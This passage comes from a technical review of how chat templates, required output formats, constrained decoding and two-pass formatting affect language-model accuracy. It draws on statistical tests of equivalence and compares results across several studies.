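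Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, found a faulty template in a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Over 3,991 questions, the fault lowered accuracy by 4.76 points on multiple-choice questions and 5.81 points on free-form ones. Accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points on questions that required combining two facts. Because accuracy fell on both multiple-choice and free-form questions, a fault in one scoring rule is unlikely to explain all of the loss.

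A model's own chat template does not always give the highest accuracy. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the chat template lowered accuracy for all six models tested, usually substantially. *CaLLM* (2026) compared Gemma 3's chat template with the older Alpaca format on two sets of tasks. On the first set, Alpaca scored 0.31 and the chat template 0.21. The gaps were largest on tasks that needed structured output, and rigid scoring may partly explain them. On the second set, the averages were almost equal (0.34 and 0.35), but one template did better on tasks that involved writing and the other on tasks that involved choosing.

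*As a Language Model* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the markers change what a model computes. When describing themselves, models disclaimed inner experience more often with the chat template and used the language of experience more often without it. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations brought back the disclaimers without the template, an effect that scoring rules cannot produce.

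Some markers also carry meaning. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept a passage identical and changed only the tag naming its source, such as the user or a tool. This affected whether models pointed out errors in the passage. A developer who swaps such a tag gives the model new information about the conversation, even if the visible text stays the same.

### Runs that differ without any change

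Identical requests often get different replies, even at temperature zero, so we need to know how often answers change under a fixed template before attributing a change to a new one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives two reasons for this variation. Providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the token scores for yours. Identical requests may also run on different hardware.

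The changes are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation directly on several kinds of hardware and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. A model is therefore most likely to change its answer on a rerun when it is nearly undecided, which is also when, on the strict view, a template should matter most.

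The size of this noise floor depends on the model and on what we count. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini produced different text about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. Different text may still contain the same decision. Yagubyan counted verdicts and found that at temperature zero, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority verdict for the same question. Some of these differences may be due to response order, if this experiment shuffled which response came first, as the main one did. In *JudgeSense*, where nearly all the judges ran at temperature zero, agreement with an identical repeat ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the judge and the task.

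*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and also asked the same questions again unchanged. Only one model, gpt-6-luna, changed its answers clearly more often after reordering than after repetition. Without the repeats, ordinary noise in the other models' answers would have looked like an effect of order.

Noise can also hide a real effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, both directly and through agent software that handled items in batches of fifty and had no temperature setting they could control. With the agent software, the judge's agreement with itself on coherence ratings fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, while its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between the two, which measures the effect of rewording, therefore shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, making the judge appear less sensitive to wording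 when it had only become less reliable. For this reason, the team did not interpret any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

### What an unchanged score can hide

Suppose a developer tests a new template on 1,000 questions. Sixty answers go from right to wrong and sixty from wrong to right. Accuracy is the same, but 12% of the answers have changed, and more if some wrong answers changed to different wrong answers.

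That rate is plausible. In Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median share of questions that changed between right and wrong was also 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the answer options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The model QwQ-32B then missed 32 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 32 it had missed, so its accuracy did not change. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate it) lost 150 and gained 158, so its accuracy rose by less than a point while 30% of its results changed.

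However, the small model's answers also varied without shuffling. When Ku asked it each question five times in this condition, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of questions, compared with 89% for QwQ-32B. Much of the change after shuffling may therefore have been noise. An unchanged score and a raw count of changed answers are both weak evidence about whether a template is neutral.

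### Testing for equality instead of difference

In a second invented case, a new format is tested on 500 questions. 20 answers that were right become wrong and 15 that were wrong become right, so accuracy falls by one point. Because both formats faced the same questions, we can use a paired test, which looks only at the 35 questions where the result changed. The usual one, McNemar's test, checks whether losses and gains are more unequal than chance would make them. 35 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 about half the time, so the fall is nowhere near statistically significant.

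Many people would now report that the format made no difference. But the test only failed to find a difference, and a small enough test will fail to find almost anything. The uncertainty in the change is

standard error = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n = √(15 + 20 − 25/500) / 500 ≈ 0.0118

or 1.18 points. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −2.9 points to +0.9. The data are compatible with a small gain and also with a loss of nearly three points.

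In an equivalence test, the developer first declares a margin, the largest change that wouldn't matter, and then tries to rule out anything larger. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one against a loss beyond the margin and one against a gain beyond it. At the usual 5% level, both succeed exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. With a two-point margin, our format fails because the interval reaches −2.9. This result neither establishes nor refutes neutrality within two points.

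More questions would narrow the interval. Singh gives the number needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)² × share of questions that change

Here *m* is the margin as a fraction. In our example the results changed on 7% of the questions, so a two-point margin needs about 1,080 questions and a one-point margin four times as many. The difficulty of the questions enters the formula only through how often their results change. Of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, about 71% could show neither a difference nor equality within two points.

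Ku tested three prompts for both differences and equivalence. One only asked for the answer, one added an expert role and a method of reasoning, and one demanded a single letter. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between prompts for any of the eight models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also passed all nine equivalence tests with a two-point margin, but the two small distilled models passed none, so the lack of a significant difference does not establish that all eight were equally steady.

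The two strong models passed, which is good evidence that their accuracy is stable, but their high scores made passing easier. GPT-5 got at least 98.6% right with every prompt, so switching between any two prompts could have changed whether its answer was correct on no more than 3% of the questions.

Whether two conditions count as equivalent depends as much on the margin allowed as on the data. *MisconceptDialogue* compared 15 pairs of experimental conditions and found only three equivalent within five points, but all 15 within ten. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a difference of ten points between the languages. Twelve models passed, including four with statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points. That may be close enough for calibrating puzzles, but few developers would accept a new template that lowered scores by 4.8 points.

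Even meeting a strict margin on accuracy doesn't show that a template is fully neutral. The template that lost 60 correct answers and gained 60 others has a 90% interval of −1.8 to +1.8 points for the change in accuracy, so it would pass with a two-point margin.

### What a claim of neutrality should report

Singh proposes a five-part standard for compressed models: a declared margin, a paired test at that margin, the share of questions that changed, the sample size against the number required, and the result for every question. Presentation changes need a little more, because the layout can affect the scoring and because many decisions are unstable already. At a minimum, a developer who calls a change neutral should give:

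- the decision compared and the rule for reading it from a reply, with a check by people that the rule works equally well in both presentations
- the margin, chosen before the test, and the reason for it
- the number of questions, and the paired difference with its 90% interval
- how many answers went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another
- the same counts for the old presentation run twice, with the same model and settings
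- the individual results, so that others can repeat the analysis

Refusals and open choices may have no right answer, so for these the counts should cover every change of decision. The claim should also name the templates and models tested, because Sclar and colleagues found that a template that suited one model often didn't suit another. Published claims of equivalence rarely meet even the shorter standard. Singh examined 16 such claims about compressed models, and none came with a margin declared in advance or question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim.

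## Does requiring a structured format lower accuracy?

Requiring a structured format can lower accuracy. Researchers have measured losses of more than 30 percentage points, but also no loss and even gains, sometimes with the same model. Differences in how long the required format was and whether the model had room to reason before it answered explain much of the disagreement.

### The 2024 dispute

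In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of getting structured output from five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. The first was JSON mode, which they assumed worked by constrained decoding. The second was a prompt that asked for JSON, XML or YAML and gave a schema, a description of the required fields. The third was two-pass formatting. The schemas were short, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and most scores were averages over nine slightly different prompts.

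Accuracy on reasoning tasks usually fell, often most in JSON mode. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.6% of a set of school mathematics problems in plain text, 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 29.9% in JSON mode. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, it scored 56.7%, 25.2% and 1.8% under the same three conditions. Its JSON-mode replies to this puzzle all put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Two-pass formatting scored about the same as plain text for most models.

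A structured format could instead raise accuracy when the task was only to choose a label. Choosing among 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the right diagnosis 41.6% of the time in plain text, 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format kept the model to the permitted answers.

Some of the losses had little to do with reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's score on the mathematics problems dropped from 86.5% to 23.4% with a JSON schema, but about 60% of those replies could not be parsed as JSON. The model scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema.

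Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which sells structured-generation software and so had a commercial interest in the answer. Anyone can check his complaints, though, because Tam and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' replies. His main complaint was that the prompts weren't comparable. Tam and colleagues described how the reply should look in the plain-text prompt, but in a JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter puzzle they told the model only that it must use "the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields.

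Kurt also objected to the scoring. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the answers from the replies. Kurt rescored one file of Llama 3 8B's plain-text replies to the puzzle. Accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku and 61% with a looser set of patterns. The plain-text scores therefore depended on a second model to extract the answers, a step that structured output is meant to make unnecessary.

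Kurt then reran three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and better JSON prompts. Structured generation scored slightly higher on all three, by 78% to 77%, 77% to 73% and 44% to 41%. The four-point gap, on the last-letter puzzle, amounts to six of its 150 questions. Both runs of that puzzle used the same prompt asking for JSON, but Kurt constrained the output in only one. This is reasonable evidence that constrained decoding did no harm there, but the test didn't measure whether asking for JSON did.

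### How blocking tokens changes the probabilities

Constrained decoding can change a reply even when the prompts are fair. At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest:

P(token | format enforced) = P(token) / P(all allowed tokens), for every allowed token

As noted earlier, this check ignores where the allowed tokens will lead.

Suppose a model starts its reply with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. The reply would fit the format 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

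| Opening | No constraint | Valid replies, as a share of all replies | Blocking token by token | Keeping only whole valid replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 6% | 60% | 14% |
| B | 40% | 36% | 40% | 86% |

The format allows both openings, so blocking invalid tokens one at a time leaves A at 60% and then forces an ending the model would have written only a tenth of the time. The ideal constraint described earlier discards invalid replies and keeps the valid ones in proportion, which gives A only 0.06 / 0.42, or 14%. Lee and colleagues explain that sampling exactly from this ideal distribution is impractical, so software can only approximate it.

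Research on decoding treats the 14% as correct and the 60% as a distortion. Neutrality, though, is judged against what the model did before anyone imposed a format. If A and B are the decisions themselves, blocking token by token preserves them perfectly, while the ideal constraint changes them.

Token-by-token blocking does harm when the answer is determined later in the reply. Suppose that after A, the model answers yes in a full sentence 90% of the time, which the format forbids, and otherwise writes a bare "no", which the format allows. Without the constraint, 54% of all replies begin with A and answer yes, but with token-by-token blocking, every reply that begins with A answers no.

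### Formats that leave no room for reasoning

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it computes each token in a fixed number of stages, however long the question is. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) uses this fact to prove a limit on what a model can compute in some formats.

A proof by Banerjee and colleagues covers grammars (sets of rules for valid output) that allow only a finite list of final answers, such as yes and no. Under such a grammar, the model has at most a fixed number of tokens to compute with. They showed that it can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve. This class probably doesn't include finding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If it did, two classes of problem that most theorists believe are different would be the same.

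The limit no longer applies if the model can reason before it answers. Each token of reasoning can record one step of an algorithm, and the reasoning can get longer as the problem grows. Banerjee and colleagues proved that, for any polynomial-time algorithm, some model can carry it out under a grammar that allows reasoning before a valid answer.

The theorem applies to a JSON schema that contains only a yes-or-no field. It doesn't apply to one with an open-ended reasoning field, because such a field allows infinitely many replies. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to grammars of that kind. The theorem also concerns which kinds of problem models can solve in principle, so it doesn't estimate how many test questions a real model will get wrong.

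Their experiments suggest that the lack of reasoning lowers accuracy more than the blocked tokens do. They gave nine models mathematics problems with variables in place of numbers and asked for a formula. Without reasoning, average accuracy was 27.0% when the models answered freely and 28.3% when a grammar enforced the form of the answer. It was 31.6% when the models could reason first, without a grammar. So the grammar did not lower average accuracy when the models answered without reasoning, perhaps because it also prevented some syntax errors.

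### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues published the comparison that the 2024 dispute had lacked. Ten models answered the same questions in free form, then with a prompt that requested a format, then with both that prompt and constrained decoding. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language), each with a section for reasoning followed by one for the answer. The reasoning tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles.

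For the open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement also raised the share of syntactically valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%. The models differed widely, with requests alone lowering accuracy by an average of 6.6 points for Qwen3 8B and less than one point for OLMo 3.1 32B.

Results from the 72 combinations of open model, task and format support the same conclusion. At least one of the two steps had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them, and the request alone had a significant effect in 36 of those 39. Adding worked examples or a fuller description of the schema didn't remove most of the loss.

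Individual answers changed far more than average accuracy did. The models got 61.5% of questions right in free form, and about a quarter of those answers flipped to wrong, as reported earlier, which is roughly 15% of all questions. Accuracy fell by only about four points when the prompt requested a format without enforcing it, so roughly 11% of questions must have gone from wrong to right. Lee and colleagues took one sample per question at a temperature of 1, so some of these flips may be sampling noise.

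But noise can't fully explain the flips, because their rate varied with the difference in length between the structured and free-form replies. Over 40% of right answers became wrong when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer, and the rate was lowest when the two were about the same length. Most structured replies were shorter, with a median difference of 162 tokens, which suggests that the models were leaving out reasoning.

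The scoring method explains only part of the reported loss on mathematics. The average loss was 10.1 points when fixed rules extracted the answers and 6.6 points when a judge model compared each answer with the correct one. The loss was larger under the fixed rules because they missed right answers inside unfamiliar markup. The science questions and logic puzzles were multiple-choice and needed no judge.

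Writing also got worse when the prompt asked for LaTeX, with a judge model rating Qwen3 32B's essays and other pieces 6.8 points lower. To check whether the markup itself had lowered the ratings, Lee and colleagues removed it and had the prose judged alone. The loss was 7.8 points.

#### Newer closed models

Average accuracy rose for three of the four closed models when the prompt only requested a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 2.5 each. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Structured output therefore does not always lower accuracy.

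A format can change a model's decisions even if its average effect on accuracy is near zero. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on the logic puzzles rose by 13.5 points with JSON. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles that the model solved only with a format, and found that most of its free-form failures were real reasoning errors. The template seems to have made the model work through the clues in a more reliable order. A developer may welcome this, but it means the format isn't neutral.

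Enforcing a format could also lower accuracy far more than requesting it. When constrained decoding enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points when the prompt requested XML without enforcement, and enforcing JSON did not lower it. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI had trained the model for enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars.

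Requesting a format was found to lower accuracy more than enforcing it, but that result is an average over particular models and grammars. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but often hurt instruction-tuned models, at least on tasks that involved generating text.

### Valid JSON with the wrong contents

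Enforcing a format lowered accuracy much more in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, May 2026), which studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 simple problems each. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another the decoder enforced a schema whose only field was the answer.

| | JSON requested | Answer-only schema enforced |
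| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid under the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and usable by software | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The fall in correct answers overstates the loss for a developer who needs usable output, because many of the correct answers in the first column were in JSON that a program would have rejected. That developer loses only one point. However, the failures shift from malformed JSON to valid JSON with wrong answers. Software can detect malformed JSON and retry the request, but it will accept a wrong answer in a valid object.

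Accuracy fell most on two-step arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%. Only a third of the replies to these problems were valid when the prompt just asked for JSON, so the models were often writing something besides the required object. If they were writing out their working, the enforced schema prevented it, which is the situation Banerjee and colleagues analyze. SmolLM2, however, got more answers right under enforcement, because it did so badly when writing JSON without it.

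In Ray's other main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% of the entries right when the prompt asked for JSON, but 48.0% when the schema was enforced. In 102 of the 104 failures under the enforced schema, only the meeting length was wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a schema-valid entry for 180 minutes.

This result is hard to explain by blocked tokens alone. All 200 entries were already valid when the prompt only requested JSON, and blocking invalid tokens should hardly affect a model that was going to write valid JSON anyway. The enforced version must have differed in some other way. For example, a decoder may require a particular field order or spacing, although a program reading the finished JSON would accept any. A developer who turns on a schema also gets these hidden conventions. The experiment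 shows that the whole serving setup can change decisions, but not that grammar enforcement will generally halve a model's accuracy.

### A long schema and a short token limit

In June 2026, Fan, whose spare-capacity theory was described earlier, reported large drops in accuracy for some models. On 100 of the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in free form and 52.5% in JSON. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both formats.

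The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long, while the free-form prompt was 82. The JSON prompt required the model to restate the problem, list known values, identify potential pitfalls and check every step, among other things. A model might do worse simply because it has more instructions to follow, so Fan added a third prompt that required nearly the same contents in ordinary prose.

| Model | Free form | Detailed prose | JSON |
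| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra instructions lowered the two weaker models' scores by about eight points each, and requiring JSON lowered them by another 28 and 19 points. This comparison is better controlled than the earlier studies because it separates the effect of asking for more content from the effect of requiring brackets and field names.

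For Haiku, however, the control doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON replies, and nearly all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's JSON score rose to 84.0%, which is 4.7 points below free form and slightly above the score for detailed prose under the original limit. The token limit therefore caused most of the 36-point loss, which a developer could have avoided by raising it.

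GPT-4o mini's results are better evidence for Fan's theory. None of its JSON replies hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. It also lost 24 points on a test of tracking objects through swaps and 19 on a broad test of law, physics and philosophy. Haiku's score on the broad test rose by two points, but only because a 15-point gain in law outweighed a 13-point loss in physics. Fan suggests that fields for analyzing each option help with legal questions, while physics questions need an unbroken derivation.

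Shortening the schema removed most of the accuracy loss. With just a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored about as well as in free form, or better. The larger GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when the schema had only an answer field, but recovered to 58.7% when Fan added the reasoning field. The other models lost at most about five points with the answer-only schema. Fan requested that schema but didn't enforce it, so these models could still write some reasoning.

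Forced function calling produced the lowest score. In function calling, a model returns values for a program to act on instead of a message to a person. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer this way, it wrote no visible reasoning first and got 10% of the problems right, compared with 60% in free form. When the model could choose whether to call the function, it usually answered in ordinary text and scored 57%. It scored 51% in JSON mode, which required valid JSON but no particular fields. With 100 problems, the drop from 60% to 51% wasn't statistically significant.

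One result weakens Fan's contrast between strong and weak models. Sonnet scored 93% with the long schema in one batch of tests but 60% and 63% in later reruns, while its scores in the other conditions barely moved. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how Anthropic was running the model. That may be right, but we would also expect a drop limited to the long schema if that schema hurts Sonnet's accuracy more than the original runs suggest.

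### Claude Haiku 4.5 in two experiments

Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from requiring a structured format for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Fan found a 36-point drop. Both studies used competition mathematics and requested JSON in the prompt. The first row below comes from Lee and colleagues and the others from Fan.

| Problems | Schema | Token limit | Free form | JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
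| Mixed difficulty | Reasoning and answer | 8,192 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Hardest level | Reasoning and answer | 2,048 | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Hardest level | Long | 8,192 | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| Hardest level | Long | 2,048 | 88.7% | 52.5% |

The harder problems can't be the main reason for the disagreement. Haiku did almost as well on them in free form, and a short schema didn't lower its accuracy on them either. The long schema mattered because it made replies long enough for the low limit to cut them off. When the limit was high enough to avoid this, the long schema lowered accuracy by about five points, and its extra instructions may account for some of that drop.

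The two studies agree about Haiku when their conditions match, and Fan's headline figure for Haiku mostly measures unfinished replies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their schemas were fairly simple and that more complex ones could give different results.

### Does Opus 4.7 lose accuracy on hard problems?

Fan also argues that the strongest models seem immune only because researchers test them on problems that are too easy. The main evidence is that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in free form and 91.0% with JSON.

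The difference between those percentages comes from 13 problems, ten that Opus solved only in free form and three that it solved only with JSON. If the format had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On 198 graduate-level science questions the split was 17 to 9, which isn't significant either.

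Fan decided to combine the two tests only after seeing the data, and the combined result was significant (p = 0.024). Including the 500 very hard mathematics problems described earlier, on which gains and losses were almost equal, raises p to 0.17. Fan has a reason to leave those out, since the theory predicts no effect where a model fails most of the problems anyway, but the reason was given afterwards and so is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

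Opus may still be affected. The AIME result is compatible with anything from almost no loss to a loss of about ten points, and its direction fits Fan's theory. A larger test of suitable difficulty could show whether Opus loses accuracy. The theory predicts the largest losses where a model gets between 50% and 70% of questions right, but Fan couldn't find a public mathematics benchmark on which Opus scores in that range.

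### No causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o's answers in 43 of 48 scenarios, which is the strongest published support for neutrality. They addressed Kurt's criticism by building every prompt from the same parts and changing only the template for the reply. Each format had a field for reasoning and a field for the answer. In the main experiments, the prompt requested the format but nothing enforced it.

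Yuan and colleagues compared JSON, XML and YAML with plain text on eight tasks, which makes 24 comparisons. They counted each one twice, at the 5% and 10% significance levels, to get 48. Format had a significant effect in two of the 24 comparisons at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one, and in three at the 10% level, where chance would produce about two. One of the significant effects was a gain, from 94.0% to 97.7% on the last-letter puzzle with YAML.

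"Causal" is also a weaker claim here than it might seem. The researchers controlled the format themselves, so any real difference in accuracy would be an effect of their change to the prompt. The analysis is mainly paired significance tests, combined over several versions of the system prompt. It also checks whether the format and the system prompt each matter, but it doesn't include an equivalence test.

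GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about running computer systems, for example, was 25% in plain text and 33% with JSON. Yuan and colleagues classed this as no effect because the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.179). Some other differences were tiny, such as 48.4% in plain text and 49.5% with JSON on a set of financial questions.

The financial questions are a useful check on Fan's theory because they are hard for the model, which gets half of them wrong. A short schema did not measurably lower its accuracy on them. Fan's own tests of GPT-4o found no drop either, with accuracy of 56.3% in free form and 58.7% with the short schema. For this model, schema length seems to matter more than task difficulty.

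Yuan and colleagues found causal effects in 7 of 24 scenarios for a group of smaller models, compared with 5 of 48 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it replies, was consistently resilient. The smaller models' results fit the losses that Lee and colleagues measured in open models. A null result for GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to how a smaller model will perform with the same schema.

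## Does deciding first and formatting afterwards make the format neutral?

When a schema might make a model less accurate, a developer can have the model answer first and apply the schema afterwards. This usually restores most of the accuracy lost to the schema. But the format is neutral only if the formatting step copies the answer exactly, and a language model doesn't always do that.

### Three ways to decide first

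Formatting with ordinary code gives the strongest guarantee, because code can't change a finished decision unless it has a bug. But the program has to find the decision first. If it converts "Possible but limited", the Efficient reply about the raccoon, to "true", it settles a question the model left open. Developers can avoid this by asking for a little structure in the free reply, such as a last line containing only the chosen letter, though that is still a small format requirement.

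*LLM StructCore* (2026) describes a compromise of this kind for a form with 134 fields. A model with 4 billion parameters failed to produce valid JSON more than 30% of the time when filling in the whole form directly. When it instead wrote a nine-field summary that code expanded into the full form, every reply was valid. Over 85% of the remaining errors came from facts the model had missed rather than facts the code had misplaced. Using Claude instead of code for the second step gave worse results.

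With two-pass formatting, the risk is that the second call copies the first answer wrongly. Let ε be the probability, for a given input, that the second call ends with a different decision from the first. Then

|P(d | x, f) − P(d | x)| ≤ ε, for every decision d

because a decision can gain probability only from replies that the second call changed to it, and lose probability only from replies that the second call changed to something else. If the second call miscopies no more than 1% of decisions on any input, it can't move a refusal rate by more than one percentage point. Developers can estimate the error rate by comparing each draft with its formatted version. Both come from the same run, so the ordinary randomness of the first answer doesn't disturb the comparison.

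The second call can go to a different model. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of agents, lets each agent reason in plain text and by default has GPT-4.1 mini convert the result to JSON. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) adds constrained decoding to the second step, which guarantees a valid format but doesn't guarantee that the content is copied correctly.

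Private reasoning before a formatted reply doesn't guarantee neutrality, since the model has already seen the format request. Lee and colleagues found little sign that the request disturbed the reasoning. At most 3% of the sentences in any model's private reasoning mentioned formats, and questions that needed long reasoning in free form tended to need it when the prompt requested a format too (correlation 0.72). But two stretches of reasoning can be equally long and reach different answers. Reasoning first also helps only if the answer depends on the reasoning, which isn't always the case.

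### How much accuracy comes back

Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of open model, task and format. Two passes gave significantly higher accuracy than one in 42 of them and significantly lower accuracy in two. Private reasoning helped in 43 combinations and hurt in 11, eight of them on the logic puzzles.

Some of those changes had nothing to do with formatting, because turning on private reasoning also changed the free-form scores. On the logic puzzles, Qwen3 32B rose from 64.8% to 77.0%, while OLMo 3 7B fell from 69.3% to 51.7%. It is fairer to compare formatted and free-form replies that both follow private reasoning. In that comparison, formatting lowered no model's score by more than about three points on any task, averaged over the four formats. Formatting was then nearly harmless to average accuracy, but a developer who turns on private reasoning for this purpose makes a much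 bigger change than the format did.

Two passes recovered less of the lost score on the writing test. One model lost 15.7 points when it wrote LaTeX directly and 7.0 when it wrote freely first. Qwen3 32B's loss fell from 6.8 points to 0.5. SmolLM3 3B, the smallest model, also did slightly better in two passes without private reasoning, but with private reasoning its loss rose from 6.5 points to 12.9. Removing the LaTeX from the output didn't change the score, so the prose itself had got worse.

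Writing is a hard test for a second pass because an essay has no single decision to copy. The second pass can garble the explanation on a multiple-choice question and still give the right letter, but any sentence it drops or rewords in an essay may lower the score.

Fan tried a simpler method on the same hundred hard mathematics problems. A single prompt told the model to think in ordinary language first and then put its solution into JSON.

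| Model | Free form | Think first, then JSON | JSON throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 82.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 58.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 56.7% | 37.4% |

With the think-first prompt, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o mini about 87%. Fan takes this as evidence that formatting competes with reasoning for capacity. However, the think-first prompt was only 522 characters, so it can't have contained the 1,774-character schema that caused the loss. As described earlier, a short schema removed most of the loss without delaying the formatting. The recovery may therefore be due as much to the simpler JSON as to the order of the steps.

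The format request was also in the prompt while the models reasoned, which could explain why Haiku and GPT-4o mini didn't recover completely. When Fan used two separate rounds, Haiku scored 86% against 87% in free form, and GPT-4o mini scored 59% against 60%. With 100 problems, a one-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance.

GPT-4o more than recovered its loss, scoring five points above its free-form accuracy. Like GPT-5.4 nano's gain on the logic puzzles, this gain, if real, counts against neutrality just as a five-point loss would. Fan suspects that the much longer two-phase prompt helped GPT-4o organize its work. With two separate rounds, GPT-4o scored 51%, compared with 56% in free form.

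Fan also turned on extended thinking, Anthropic's version of private reasoning, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the AIME problems. The gap between free form and JSON narrowed to 2.3 points, or three problems out of 133, and was still not statistically significant.

### What the second pass changes

In Lee and colleagues' results, the second pass often changed accuracy, which pure copying would not do. Reformatting raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the science questions by about seven points over free form. On the logic puzzles, when the first pass included private reasoning, a second pass without such reasoning raised all six models' accuracy by 9 to 14 points on average. Either the second pass changed some answers or it made them easier for the scoring program to find. Some first passes may have run out of tokens before reaching an answer, leaving the second pass to supply one.

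The second pass could also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Qwen3 8B solved 63.1% of the logic puzzles in free form. When the second prompt described a LaTeX format without worked examples, reformatting lowered the score by 36.3 points. With worked examples, reformatting raised it three to five points above the free-form score. The first prompt was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the formatting request was written.

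A model trained specifically for conversion does better. In *SLOT*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to turn free text into JSON and tested them on more than 9,000 texts, including biographies, restaurant descriptions and software bug reports. Their best version, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with constrained decoding, matched the required schema 99.5% of the time and scored 94.0% for content similarity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given only a prompt, scored 74.7% and 73.9% on the same measures. Most of Claude's deficit came from one of the five datasets, where it matched the schema only 11.8% of the time. Its content similarity on the other four averaged about 90%.

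The 94.0% is a similarity score. Wang and colleagues used a language model to measure how close each value was in meaning to the value in a reference answer, and gave missing fields a zero. The score therefore doesn't show that 6% of decisions changed. A harmless paraphrase can lose points on this scale, while "approved" and "not approved" may score as fairly similar. Valid output could still score badly. On one dataset, all the JSON from a Qwen model with constrained decoding was valid, but its content similarity was only 53.5%.

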